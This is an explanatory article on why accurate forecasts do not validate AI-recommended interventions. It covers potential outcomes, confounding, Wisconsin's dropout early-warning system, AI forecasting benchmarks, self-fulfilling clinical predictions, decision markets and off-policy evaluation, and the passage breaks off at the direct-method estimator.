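# Testing Whether AI-Recommended Interventions Would Have Worked

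## Forecasting an outcome and recommending an action

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, while a recommendation to act depends on comparing what would happen with and without the action. AI systems now supply both to schools, hospitals, courts and welfare offices. Anyone can check a forecast by waiting for the event, but checking a recommendation requires comparing what happened with what would have happened under the other choice, which nobody observed. The recommended action is an *intervention*, meaning any action taken to change an outcome, such as a tutoring offer, a drug dose or a tax rule.

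In 2012 Wisconsin's education department launched the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which estimates the chance that a public school student in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time. It uses more than 40 facts about each student, such as test scores, family income and the size of the school, and labels the student low, moderate or high risk. The department advises counsellors to attend to the high-risk group first, and lets each school choose what help to give. A school that chooses tutoring is relying on three separate claims: that these students will drop out, that tutoring would change that, and that giving tutors to the students with the highest predicted risk is the best available way to allocate them.

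*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) analyzes nearly a decade of DEWS data. The forecasts sorted students well. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 70% of the high-risk group and about 90% of students statewide. The benefit of the labels to students is much less clear. DEWS assigns labels by dividing a continuous score at fixed cutoffs, so students just either side of a cutoff are nearly alike except for the label. Comparing them gave an estimated 5% increase in the likelihood of on-time graduation, with a 95% confidence interval from -2% to 12%. This estimate combines the effect of the label with the effect of whatever the school did in response, which may have been tutoring or nothing.

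Perdomo and colleagues argue that a much cheaper rule for deciding which students get help, using only facts about schools and districts, would have raised graduation at least as much as the individual scores did. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. The argument assumes that help works equally well on any student who is not already very likely to graduate. Under that assumption, it holds across the whole range of effects they estimated.

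### Potential outcomes, policies and regret

Statisticians distinguish such claims using a notation that Donald Rubin introduced in 1974. Let the outcome Y be 1 if a student graduates on time and 0 if not. Each student has two *potential outcomes*: Y(1), the result with tutoring, and Y(0), the result without it. The number in brackets marks the action, not the result. The *treatment effect* is the difference between the two potential outcomes, and its average over the population, E[Y(1) - Y(0)], is the *average treatment effect*.

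A *policy* is a rule that says which intervention each case receives. It takes what the school knows about a student, X, and returns an action, policy(X). Its *policy value* is the average outcome if the school applied the rule to everyone:

V(policy) = E[Y(policy(X))]

*Regret* is the policy value lost by choosing the recommended policy instead of the best available one. An example with four invented students illustrates these quantities.

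| Student | Without tutoring, Y(0) | With tutoring, Y(1) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | -1 |

Tutoring keeps A from dropping out, makes no difference to B or C, and harms D, perhaps by taking up time that D needed for something else. The average treatment effect is zero, and a school that looked only at this average would cancel the programme. Suppose, though, that the school can tutor only one student. If it tutors A, three of the four graduate and the policy value is 0.75. If it tutors B, the value is 0.5, so a rule that picks B has a regret of 0.25. Even a perfect forecast of who will drop out without help would be the same for A and B, because both would drop out, although only A would benefit from tutoring. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that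 in real programmes, too, an average effect of zero can mean either that the intervention does nothing or that the average hides groups that respond differently.

### The missing column

No school ever sees that whole table. Each student either gets the tutor or does not, so every row is missing one outcome, a gap that statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. The missing outcome, the one that would have occurred under the action not taken, is the *counterfactual*. Researchers in explainable AI use the word differently. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) describes a counterfactual as an edited input that would flip the model's own prediction, such as a CV with "Python" added. *Counterfactual validity* in the causal sense is the degree to which a model's claims about outcomes under untaken actions are true. An edit that flips a prediction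 does not show that such claims are true, because the prediction can change without anything changing in the world.

The usual way of testing a predictive model doesn't work for recommendations, because each student's record is missing one of the two potential outcomes. To test a forecast, a researcher holds back the outcomes of some past students, has the model predict them and counts the errors. For the recommendation "tutor student A", the held-back record shows only that A had no tutor and dropped out, which is Y(0). Whether the recommendation was right also depends on Y(1), the outcome with a tutor, which was never observed. A larger test set doesn't solve this, because every added record is also missing an outcome.

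Sometimes a forecast is enough to choose an action. Liu and colleagues retell a parable about a person deciding whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it does not affect the rain, and everybody knows what an umbrella does, so a forecast of rain settles the decision and old weather records are a fair test of the forecaster. A forecast of recovery does not settle whether a doctor should prescribe a drug, because the patient's recovery may depend on the prescription. Tutoring is like the drug in this respect. A few social programmes may be closer to the umbrella. In Los Angeles, researchers have tried to predict who will become homeless so that the county can offer them cash. If the money nearly always works, the main difficulty is finding the right people.

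Comparing past students who had a tutor with those who did not can mislead, because the two groups may have differed from the start. *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring* (2026) studies short sessions with human tutors inside a mathematics platform, where students choose whether to get tutoring and their underlying ability, which is not measured directly, changes as they learn. A raw comparison would understate the benefit of tutoring if mostly struggling students ask for help, and overstate it if mostly keen students do. This problem is called *confounding*, and it occurs when something affects both who gets the treatment and how they fare. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, but they must then assume that treatment was as good as random among students with the same measured characteristics X. That assumption can fail if, for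 example, a teacher sent students to tutoring on a hunch that was never recorded.

Confounding also misleads people about what to change. *Early Academic Capital as the Causal Origin of Dropout* (2026), a study of an engineering curriculum, estimated the direct effect on dropout of having to repeat the gateway algebra course at 12.7 percentage points, and the effect of poor early academic progress at substantially more. It concluded that changing the variables most strongly associated with dropout would not be the most efficient way to reduce it. That conclusion also comes from observational records, so it depends on the same kind of assumption.

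Past records may also lack any cases of the action being considered. If a school always gave a tutor to every student with poor attendance, no adjustment to its records can show how those students would have done without one. *Overlap* is the condition that every action a new policy would take was sometimes taken in similar past cases. *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data* (2026) simulates support policies using records that contain no interventions at all. It calls its results "model-implied", meaning that they follow from the model, and whether they are true of students depends on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data. Most such calculations also assume that tutoring one student does not affect other students' outcomes, which is doubtful where friends study together.

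Randomisation deals with both confounding and lack of overlap. If a coin flip determines who gets a tutor, the two groups differ only by chance, and every student had some chance of either action. In a 2014 trial described by Perdomo and colleagues, the US Department of Education randomly assigned about half of 73 schools, with roughly 38,000 students in total, to adopt an early warning system. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in those schools, but the researchers found no effect on suspensions or low grades. In a six-year trial at Georgia State University, cited by Liu and colleagues, data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. Even a trial gives only group averages, and how each student would have fared under the other action remains unknown. Where nobody has run a trial, researchers may try to estimate a new policy's value from data collected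 under an old one, which they call off-policy evaluation.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts are much easier to score than recommendations. The *Brier score* is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

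*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. For example, about 70% of the students given a 70% chance of graduating should graduate. *Discrimination* is the ability to assign a higher risk of dropping out to students who will drop out than to those who will not. A forecaster can have one without the other. In a state where 90% of students graduate, predicting a 90% chance for every student is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing whom to help.

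Researchers often report discrimination as the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen dropout has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen graduate. When the outcome is rare, this measure makes models look better than they are. *Early Detection of At-Risk Students Using Machine Learning* (2024) describes a South Korean study of 165,715 high school students in which four models all scored about 0.99. The same models scored between 0.63 and 0.90 on the area under the precision-recall curve, a stricter measure that falls when many of the flagged students don't drop out.

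Wisconsin's system looks accurate or very inaccurate depending on the measure, because a system can sort students well by risk and still be wrong about most of those it flags. The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) reported that the system's predictions were wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. Since 97% of the low-risk group graduates, that figure makes sense only if it covers just the students whom the system expected not to graduate. Most of them did graduate, as did 70% of the high-risk group.

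Each of these scores compares a probability with the outcome that followed under whatever the school was already doing, so a model could score perfectly without showing whether tutoring helps. The forecast also reflects past interventions. If some past students had help and others did not, a model trained on all of them predicts a blend of the two, and Liu and colleagues warn that such a model becomes unreliable when the help expands or stops. Researchers who work on prediction accept that forecasting an outcome is different from choosing an action. *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025), itself a dropout-prediction study, cautions that even a highly accurate model is not an intervention strategy, and *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) observes that predicting a student's performance does not improve it unless somebody acts.

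### Where AI forecasting stands

AI has roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions. The main evidence comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Its questions are about events that have not happened yet, so, as Epoch AI notes, the answers cannot have leaked into a model's training data. "Dataset" questions come from series such as share prices and economic statistics, and "market" questions come from prediction platforms. The benchmark now reports a Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. Scores are adjusted for difficulty because forecasters have answered different questions.

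When Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced ForecastBench, the best models were significantly worse than the median superforecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, later measured a gap of 0.017 Brier points in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* and extrapolated that models would reach parity in November 2026. In July 2026, four months before that date, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first named system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. In a test of equal accuracy, Cassi's p-value was 0.41, and those for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries were between 0.14 and 0.16. The data therefore do not rule out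 equal accuracy, but they do not demonstrate it either.

Good Judgment, a superforecasting company, disputed the parity claim in *Not So Fast*. Earlier in the year, in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, it had pointed to superforecasters' lead of 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. *Not So Fast* objects that the human baseline dates from July 2024 and comes from individuals who worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally confer and revise. It adds that some "market" questions are database look-ups, and that an older model's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices it was given. It says no one has explored whether the current leading models also rely on market prices. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time, and planned a new superforecaster round for fall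 2026.

A newer contest avoids the stale baseline by using live opponents. Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, on 1 December 2026, that ten professional forecasters from the site Metaculus had beaten a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.935). The margin had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but in 2025 he had written that language models could not compete. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) shows that he had changed his mind by August, when bots held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup. Bots now seem nearly as good as professionals at forecasting, but these contests only test questions that anyone can settle by waiting for the outcome.

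### Three kinds of AI-generated intervention

Some AI systems base their recommendations on a targeting rule learned from data. The simplest rule flags everyone whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold. More ambitious rules estimate a treatment effect for each type of person and rank people by that estimate. Other systems search for a plan inside a simulator. For example, a program might try many tax schedules on a simulated economy and keep the one with the highest policy value. The program can observe both potential outcomes in the simulator, but whether the plan would work outside it depends on whether real taxpayers respond as the simulated ones do.

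A user can also describe a situation to a language model and get advice, often with no explicit rule or dataset behind it that anyone could inspect. The same system will forecast or recommend on request, which blurs the distinction between the two. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the documentation for one commercial forecaster, describes forecasts of an outcome under an assumed condition, with both branches produced jointly to keep them coherent, although coherent branches can still both be wrong.

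Conditional forecasts can also be correct without showing whether an action would cause the outcome. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer may be yes only because a bad economy won them the election and then persisted, which is confounding again. AI has also found conditional questions harder. About a year before Alexander's November 2026 essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions, and the experts Alexander spoke to thought that AI still trailed top superforecasters on them. For causal questions, the institute is turning to *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which a researcher can reload a saved game, change exactly one thing and see the outcome both with and without the change.

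## Why an accurate forecaster can recommend actions that fail

A bot that forecasts as well as a professional could still give a school bad advice about tutoring, for several unrelated reasons. Most of them would apply even if its probabilities were exactly right.

### The same records can have different causes

Suppose a school has exam records for 200 students. Of the 100 with a tutor, 80 passed, and of the 100 without one, 50 passed. A forecaster who gives each tutored student an 80% chance of passing and each of the others a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.205.

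At least two explanations fit these records. Tutoring may raise any student's chance of passing by 30 percentage points. Or tutoring may do nothing, and the students who signed up were so keen that 80% of them would have passed anyway. The forecasts, the outcomes and every possible score are the same under both explanations, but expanding or cutting the programme would affect pass rates only under the first.

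| The school's choice | Passes if tutoring adds 30 points | Passes if tutoring does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Keep tutoring the same 100 | 130 | 130 |
| Tutor all 200 | 160 | 130 |
| Tutor nobody | 100 | 130 |

Assigning tutors by coin flip would show whether tutoring works. If it does, about 80% of the tutored group and 50% of the other group would pass. If it does nothing, about 65% of each group would pass, because the coin flips would spread the keen students evenly between the groups.

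Zezulka and Genin's *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* retells a well-known medical case with the same structure. A model, based on a study from Pittsburgh, predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and it gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk than other patients. The prediction was correct, but asthmatics died less often because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to admit only high-risk patients would have sent the asthmatics home.

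The pneumonia model estimated risk under the decisions doctors had been making, but a doctor choosing whom to admit needs the risk under the decision being considered. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) draws this distinction for child welfare hotlines, where call workers decide whether to investigate a family. Let Y be 1 if somebody reports the family again within six months. A standard model estimates E[Y | X], the chance of another report given the recorded facts X and whatever the agency usually did. The call worker needs E[Y(0) | X], the chance of another report if nobody investigates. The standard model underestimates this risk for families whom past investigations helped, so it can lead call workers to ignore the cases where investigating works best.

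Coston and colleagues instead estimate E[Y(0) | X] from the calls that nobody investigated. This works only if there is no unmeasured confounding. They consider that assumption plausible for the hotline because the records contain most of what call workers see, but they acknowledge that nobody can test it.

### High risk and high benefit

Even if a forecaster correctly estimates what happens without help, choosing whom to help also requires an estimate of what happens with it. Suppose a school has 100 tutoring places and two groups of 100 students. In group H, 60% drop out without tutoring and 58% with it, perhaps because their difficulties are mainly outside school. In group M, 30% drop out without tutoring and 15% with it. If the school gives the places to the students at highest risk, it picks group H and prevents 2 dropouts. Tutoring group M would prevent 15, so choosing by risk leads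 to 13 more dropouts even though the risk forecasts were exactly right.

Liu and colleagues write the two ways of choosing as formulas. With Y equal to 1 for a student who drops out, and t a cutoff that depends on the number of places, they come to:

- Targeting by risk: tutor if E[Y(0) | X] > t
- Targeting by effect: tutor if E[Y(0) - Y(1) | X] > t

How much it matters whether a programme targets people by risk or by benefit depends on how the two are related in that programme. In Swiss data on unemployed workers, which Zezulka and Genin had analysed earlier, training tended to help those at highest risk of long-term unemployment the most, so targeting by risk would have worked well. Caseworkers, however, had been less likely to send these workers to the best courses. In a field experiment with reminders to renew financial aid, the best students to target were those with a middling chance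 of renewing. Liu and colleagues add that an agency may prefer to help the neediest first, even if this reduces the total benefit. They object to agencies making this trade-off without examining it.

Choosing becomes harder when there are several kinds of help. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, by Liu, Barocas, Kleinberg and Levy, models a planner who can measure one thing about each person and then take at most one action. Hidden *states*, such as having enough time to study, determine each person's outcome. An action changes one state at a cost c. The *action value* of a measurement is the average improvement in outcomes, minus the cost of the actions, when the planner uses that measurement as well as possible.

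In the paper's main example, a person succeeds only if two states are both good. Suppose a student needs both enough time and knowledge of the prerequisites to pass, and a quarter of students lack each one, independently. Then out of 16 typical students, 9 have both and pass, 3 lack only time, 3 lack only the prerequisites, and 1 lacks both. Financial aid gives a student time by replacing the income from a job, and tutoring teaches the prerequisites. Assume each costs half of what a pass is worth.

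| What the school measures | Forecasting errors per 16 students | Best use of the measurement | Net gain, in passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who will fail | 0 | Do nothing | 0 |
| Who lacks time | 3 | Give aid to those 4, of whom 3 then pass | 1 |
| Who lacks only the prerequisites | 4 | Tutor those 3, who all then pass | 1.5 |

The perfect forecast has no value here because it identifies the seven students who will fail but not what each of them needs. Tutoring all seven would rescue three but cost the equivalent of three and a half passes, so the school does better to do nothing. The most useful measurement is the least accurate predictor of failure, because it picks out students for whom one particular action is enough. The paper calls this a *pivotal* measurement and suggests real equivalents. A student with a federal Pell grant, for example, is poor but in good academic standing, so that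 student probably needs money. The bull's-eye rash of Lyme disease likewise points doctors to one treatment. If helping each student costs only a tenth of the value of a pass, the perfect forecast yields a gain of 2.3 passes, compared with 4.4 for either of the other measurements.

The paper proves a general version for outcomes that depend on any number of good-or-bad states. A perfect forecast of the outcome is the best single measurement at every cost if there is a *sufficient action*, one that would produce a good outcome for everybody, whatever their states. If there is no such action, some other measurement always has a higher action value. This generally remains true when further measurements are added, unless there is a sufficient action in the cases where the forecast still affects the choice. The size of the advantage depends on costs and on how the states combine, and the published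 version of the paper says only that measuring the states "may" help considerably. The planner in the model also knows exactly how the states produce the outcome, which a real school would have to learn.

### Acting on a forecast changes the outcome

Using a forecast can change whether it comes true, sometimes in a way that makes a harmful model look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital has been treating everyone, but because the treatment has side effects, it decides to treat only the patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to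 radiotherapy, so the new rule withdraws it from the patients whom the treatment was helping.

In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60 of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 100 have fast-growing tumours, of whom 40 survive with radiotherapy and 20 without. Under the old policy, the model correctly predicts survival rates of 60% and 40%. Its discrimination, measured by the area under the ROC curve, is 0.60 (counting ties as half). After the hospital adopts the new rule, 20 more patients die and the area rises to 0.71. A hospital that monitored only this number would think the model had improved.

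Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when this can happen. They assume two groups of patients, an old policy that treated everyone or no one, and a new policy that treats only the group on one side of a cutoff. The model's discrimination will not fall if patients with a good forecast get the treatment and the treatment helps both groups at least a little, because treating only the better-off group keeps or widens the gap between them. Patients are harmed if the new policy takes the treatment away from a group that benefited from it, or gives it to a group it hurts. Both sets of conditions hold in the radiotherapy example. Neither depends on how accurate the model was on past data, so validating the model more carefully before use would not have helped.

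Under these assumptions, the same change in discrimination can be good or bad news:

| Who got the treatment before | Who gets it now | If discrimination rises | If discrimination falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Those with a good forecast | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Those with a good forecast | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Those with a bad forecast | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Those with a bad forecast | Harm | Benefit |

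A new tutoring programme for students at high risk of dropping out belongs in the last row of the table. If tutoring works, more high-risk students graduate and become harder to tell apart from everyone else. The model's discrimination then gets worse, and a school might abandon the model even though it helped students. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models with stable or rising discrimination even at ordinary treatment effects, and the area under the curve sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The table applies to a simplified setting, whereas real models use many variables and doctors rarely treated everyone or no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for working out afterwards whether a model did harm.

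Calibration, by contrast, does reveal a change in the radiotherapy example, since the model still predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients now survive. But the model would also have lost calibration if the new policy had saved lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model was calibrated on past data and its use changes who gets treated, it stays calibrated only if the treatment makes no difference to the patients whose treatment changed. A model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction has therefore not improved anybody's outcome.

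The usual remedy for lost calibration is to retrain the model on recent data, which in this example would make things worse. The retrained model would predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, the hospital would go on withholding radiotherapy, and 20% would survive. Calibration would be perfect again, but the extra deaths would continue. Zezulka and Genin consider such self-fulfilling predictions of high risk more insidious than mistakes like the one about asthma. Deaths among asthmatics sent home would have contradicted the forecast and alerted somebody, whereas deaths among patients not given radiotherapy match it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise American and European drug regulators for guidance that centres on monitoring predictive performance. They recommend giving the model to a random selection of doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors'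 patients.

In that example only the doctors changed what they did. The people whom a policy affects may also change their behaviour in response to it. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that statistical relationships estimated under one policy do not reliably predict the results of another, because they depend on what people expected under the old policy. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*. The standard example is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In past data, unemployment was lower when inflation was higher, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by tolerating higher inflation. Once workers and firms came to expect the inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and unemployment rose again.

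The critique applies to estimates of treatment effects as well as to forecasts. Suppose a trial finds that tutoring helps students who attend less than 90% of classes, and the school then promises a tutor to anyone below that line. Some students who would have attended 92% of classes may skip a few to qualify. They differ from the students in the trial, and the policy has caused them to miss lessons. Zezulka and Genin give similar cases, such as people opening new lines of credit to improve their credit scores, or staying at home because an epidemic model predicted a wave of infections. How much this matters varies a great deal. Taxpayers can often rearrange their income within weeks of a new tax rule, but a patient has no way to change a tumour's growth rate to get radiotherapy.

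### Forecasts that depend on a decision

An obvious way to get advice from a forecaster is to ask what would happen under each of two possible decisions and choose the one with the better forecast. The economist Robin Hanson proposed running companies and even governments this way, using betting markets. *Futarchy* describes a system in which elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and traders bet on how each proposed policy would affect it. Bets in one market count only if the government adopts the policy, and bets in a second market count only if it doesn't. Traders get their money back when a bet's condition isn't met. If the first market predicts clearly higher welfare than the second, the policy becomes law.

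The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that conditional prediction markets estimate the wrong quantity. In these markets, a bet counts only if B happens, so its price reflects P(A | B), the probability of A given that B occurs. A decision-maker needs P(A | do(B)), the probability of A if somebody makes B happen. The two differ whenever the decision is itself evidence about something else. Suppose traders think Tesla would do slightly better without Elon Musk, but have also heard rumours that the chair of the board hates Musk enough to wreck the company. If the chair fires Musk, the rumours are probably true, so traders expect a low share price. Market prices would then favour keeping Musk, even though every trader believes that firing him would, by itself, raise the share price. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the same general point in 2015.

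The problem can remain even when the decision follows the market price, so that nobody's hidden motives are involved. Dynomight gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Traders can buy a contract on either coin that pays $1 for heads. When the market closes, the organiser flips the coin with the more expensive contract and refunds everyone who bet on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for B if they think somebody may find out which way it lands before the market closes. If B turns out to be the heads coin, its price rises, the organiser flips it and its buyers win. If it turns out to be the tails coin, its price collapses, the organiser flips A and B's buyers get their money back.

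Bolton Bailey tried this in a real market, revealing the nature of coin B a day before the close. As Dynomight had predicted, traders bid B far above A. By the time the market closed, though, everyone knew which kind of coin B was, and the prices were right. Dynomight then described a harder case in which, on any day, the market is as likely to close without warning as the organiser is to reveal coin B. Half the time, then, the market closes before anybody learns the truth. If traders care only about average winnings, a fair price for B satisfies

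price = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41 × price)

where the last term is the refund. The solution is about 74 cents, so in the half of cases without a revelation the organiser flips the worse coin. That mistake costs only one percentage point, but it can be much larger. By the same calculation, a trick coin with a 45% chance of being the heads coin would sell for 62 cents and still beat coin A.

In his reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that prices are badly biased in both coin cases but thinks the problem is avoidable. The bias arises only when traders set a price, new information then appears, and the decision follows from that information. Hanson would therefore let people with inside knowledge trade, and announce each decision just before making it. If the timing is uncertain, the organiser can hold a new market before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options.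 These measures would fix the coin examples but seem less likely to fix the Tesla one, because a chair with a secret plan to wreck the company has good reason not to reveal it by trading.

Making some decisions at random addresses the problem directly, because a random choice doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* proposes randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a market would otherwise approve. Occasionally cancelling a good change does much less harm than imposing a bad one. Hanson expects this to produce sound estimates of what happens without a change, though estimates of what happens with it could still be biased. A commenter asked whether the bets would also have to count only when the decision was random. It seems they would, since otherwise the price would reflect both random and deliberate rejections.

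Randomness is also needed to stop experts from lying. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager who uses two markets to choose between developers A and B. The markets give A a 60% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance. An expert agrees with the figure for B but believes A's should be 70%. The expert can earn money only by correcting the forecast for A, and only if the manager hires A. The expert therefore has a reason to push B's figure below 70% so that the manager hires A, the worse developer.

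Chen and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is always the expert's best strategy only if every action has some chance of being chosen, including those that look bad. They divide the reward for a forecast by the probability of choosing the action it concerns. If the manager would hire B with a probability of only 1%, a correct forecast about B earns 100 times the normal reward when B is hired. The expert then gains nothing by influencing the choice. However, the manager must sometimes take an action that looks inferior, and the possible payouts grow without limit as the probability of taking that action shrinks. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) treats these drawbacks as the main reason to look for other designs.

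An AI system that answers conditional questions has the same problem even when no market is involved. Researchers can score its forecast of Tesla's share price "if Musk is fired" only if he is fired, and the best-scoring forecast will then be the one that treats the firing as evidence about the board. Training a system to do well on such questions would teach it to estimate P(A | B), however the questions are worded.

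### Small errors in close choices

A forecaster might avoid all these problems by predicting treatment effects directly, and still choose badly when the options have similar effects. Suppose one tutoring programme raises the graduation rate by 0.10 and another by 0.12. A forecaster who predicts 0.12 and 0.11 is off by at most 0.02 but recommends the worse programme. Another who predicts 0.30 and 0.40 is off by at least 0.20 but recommends the better one, because the choice depends only on which prediction is higher.

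Forecasting scores are particularly bad at detecting a wrong choice between programmes. If half of the students would graduate without either programme, the true graduation rates with them are 60% and 62%. The first forecaster would predict 62% and 61%, and the second 80% and 90%. An error in a predicted probability raises the expected Brier score by the square of the error, so the first forecaster's score is on average 0.00025 worse than if they had predicted the true rates, and the second's is 0.059 worse. The first forecaster's shortfall is about a seventieth of the 0.017 gap that once separated AI models from superforecasters on ForecastBench. A contest would need an enormous number of questions to detect it, and would even then rank the first forecaster, who chose the worse programme, far ahead of the second, who chose the better one.

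Accurate estimates of effects do limit the harm from a wrong choice. When a forecaster picks the wrong one of two options, the regret cannot exceed the sum of the two errors. In the example, the errors add up to 0.03 and the regret is 0.02. A forecaster with small errors can therefore lose only a little on each choice, although a small loss per student adds up across a whole state. Larger losses come from large errors that favour the wrong option. This is more likely with many options, because the option with the highest estimate often ranks first partly by luck, a problem known as the winner's curse.

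Something similar happens when a limited budget determines who gets help. Acharva and Yener (2026), in *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Distillation for Hypothetical State-Intervention Targeting Under Budget Constraints*, trained simple models to imitate complicated ones that estimate how much each person would gain from a health intervention. They then used both to choose people for hypothetical interventions against obesity, high blood sugar and smoking. In the comparison with the least agreement, about a quarter of the people selected by at least one model were selected by only one. Yet the estimated values of the two models' selections never differed by more than 0.011. That makes sense if most disagreements were about people near the cutoff, because their expected benefits were nearly equal and swapping them would hardly change the average. The values were estimated from observational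 data, so they depend on the assumption that there is no unmeasured confounding.

### When a forecast is what is missing

The opposing case is that many decisions need a better forecast and nothing else. Jon Kleinberg, one of the authors of the model of students' hidden states, had argued this eight years earlier with Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, in *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015). They divided the gain from an action into two parts:

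gain = payoff of the action, given the outcome + value of the outcome × effect of the action on it

In the umbrella decision described earlier, the second part is zero because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so the decision needs only a forecast of rain. Someone considering a rain dance needs to know the second part, which is whether dancing causes rain. The paper's main real example is hip and knee replacement in older patients. Recovery takes months, so a patient who will soon die of something else goes through the pain of surgery for very little benefit. A doctor who could predict such deaths could spare some patients the operation without a new trial of joint replacement.

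The argument is sound for decisions of this kind, and it explains why some forecasts are useful without any causal research. It requires that the action either not affect the predicted outcome or change it by a known amount, and that the value of acting be known for each possible outcome. Liu and colleagues similarly say that prediction is sufficient only where people know enough about the subject to work out the advantages and disadvantages of each alternative. As Coston and colleagues point out, child welfare decisions do not meet the first requirement, because an investigation is meant to change what happens to the child.

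A risk score can still be a good guide when the action changes the outcome, provided the benefit rises with the risk. If a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks in every kind of patient, someone with a 20% risk gains 5 percentage points and someone with a 4% risk gains 1, so ranking patients by risk also ranks them by benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give cholesterol-lowering drugs as a case where doctors expect high-risk patients to benefit most. In the earlier tutoring example, the benefit did not rise with the risk, because tutoring prevented half of the dropouts in group M but only one in thirty in group H. The score must also estimate the risk without treatment. If high-risk patients in the training data were already taking the drug, the model will underestimate their untreated risk, as happened with the asthmatics.

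These conditions are claims about cause and effect, and a record of accurate forecasts is no evidence for them. For heart drugs, the evidence comes from large randomised trials, and doctors can combine it with any good risk score. Schools seldom have comparable evidence. In Wisconsin, each school chooses its own form of help, so there is no single action whose effect anyone could have established beforehand.

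## Re-analysing past decisions to estimate a policy's value

Past decisions usually include some that a new policy would also have made, and off-policy evaluation uses those cases to estimate the new policy's value. The calculation is easiest to follow when the old policy chose actions by lottery, because the probability of each action is then known.

Suppose a school has too few tutors and assigns them by lottery. Students with good attendance have a 50% chance of getting a tutor and students with poor attendance have a 25% chance, because the school expects the first group to turn up to sessions. Somebody then proposes tutoring every student with poor attendance and nobody else. How many of these ten invented students would have passed under that rule?

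| Student | Attendance | Chance of a tutor | Had a tutor | Passed | Matches new rule | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poor | 25% | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| 2 | Poor | 25% | No | No | No | 0 |
| 3 | Poor | 25% | No | No | No | 0 |
| 4 | Poor | 25% | No | No | No | 0 |
| 5 | Good | 50% | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| 6 | Good | 50% | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| 7 | Good | 50% | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |
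| 8 | Good | 50% | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |
| 9 | Good | 50% | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |
| 10 | Good | 50% | Yes | No | No | 0 |

### Three estimators

The *direct method* fills in the missing outcomes with a predictive model. Let m(X, a) be the predicted chance of passing for a student with characteristics X who gets action a, and let n be the number of students:

V(direct) = (1/n) × sum over all students of m(X, policy(X))

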